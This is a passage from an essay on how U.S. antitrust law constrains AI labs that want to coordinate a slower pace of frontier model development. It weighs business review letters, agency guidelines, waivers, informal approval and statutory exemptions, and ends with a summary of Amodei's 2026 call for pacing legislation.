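A company requests a business review letter by describing a plan to the Department of Justice before carrying it out. The Department used these letters to give assurances to medical suppliers during the Covid pandemic. A letter covers only the plan described, and the Department can change its mind. A letter would be quite useful for a joint testing centre, because the labs could submit the contract, answer questions and remove anything the Department disliked. But it would not prevent the four subscribers or a state attorney general from suing.

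New guidelines would help more companies at once. Felstead hopes the agencies will use them to explain when a court could consider a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se. That advice would be valuable, and judges sometimes follow the agencies' thinking. But guidelines can only explain the law as the agencies understand it, and they cannot overrule *Professional Engineers*.

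Amodei's "narrow waiver" runs into the same difficulty if officials issue it on their own authority. They can promise not to bring a case, but they cannot waive a subscriber's right to sue. A waiver for "conversations" would also leave open whether labs could act on what they discussed. Two labs might discuss how dangerous their models are under the waiver's protection and then break the law by agreeing to delay them.

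Informal encouragement from officials offers even less protection. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* said that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme. The Supreme Court answered that officials might have "winked at" the programmes, but this gave no one immunity because Congress had set a specific procedure for approval and the companies had not used it. An AI lab should therefore not rely on a friendly meeting at the White House, or on the voluntary accord that several developers signed there in September.

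A statute is different because Congress can decide that a slower pace is worth having, and a judge must then apply that decision even if he thinks it mistaken. Justice Stevens told the engineers to seek this kind of exemption. The labs would have to show only that they had kept within its terms, not that the delay improves their product, that customers prefer it, or that a disaster was likely.

Congress has passed narrow exemptions for cooperation before. In 2015 it let companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and gave the measure an expiry date. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not achieve the same purpose. The government used this procedure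 during the pandemic to organise medical supplies. A plan to slow the development of better AI models would fit it awkwardly, because the act is mainly meant to ensure the country has the goods and services it needs.

An exemption permits companies to cooperate but does not require them to, so a developer that wanted to overtake the others could refuse to join. Felstead therefore thinks the cleanest solution is a law requiring developers to stop when their models cross a specified threshold. Developers would then not need to agree on anything with each other, though he thinks such a law is unlikely soon.

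By November Amodei was asking for legislation of roughly this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. According to Hot Air's summary, under the proposal the government could block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei still rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

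Asking for such a law is legally safe even if it would also hurt Anthropic's competitors. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that railroads did not violate the Sherman Act by campaigning together for laws that would harm the trucking industry. The subscribers do not oppose the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

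If Congress exempted the labs only from federal antitrust law, they could still face suits under state law, and no American statute would bind the European Commission.
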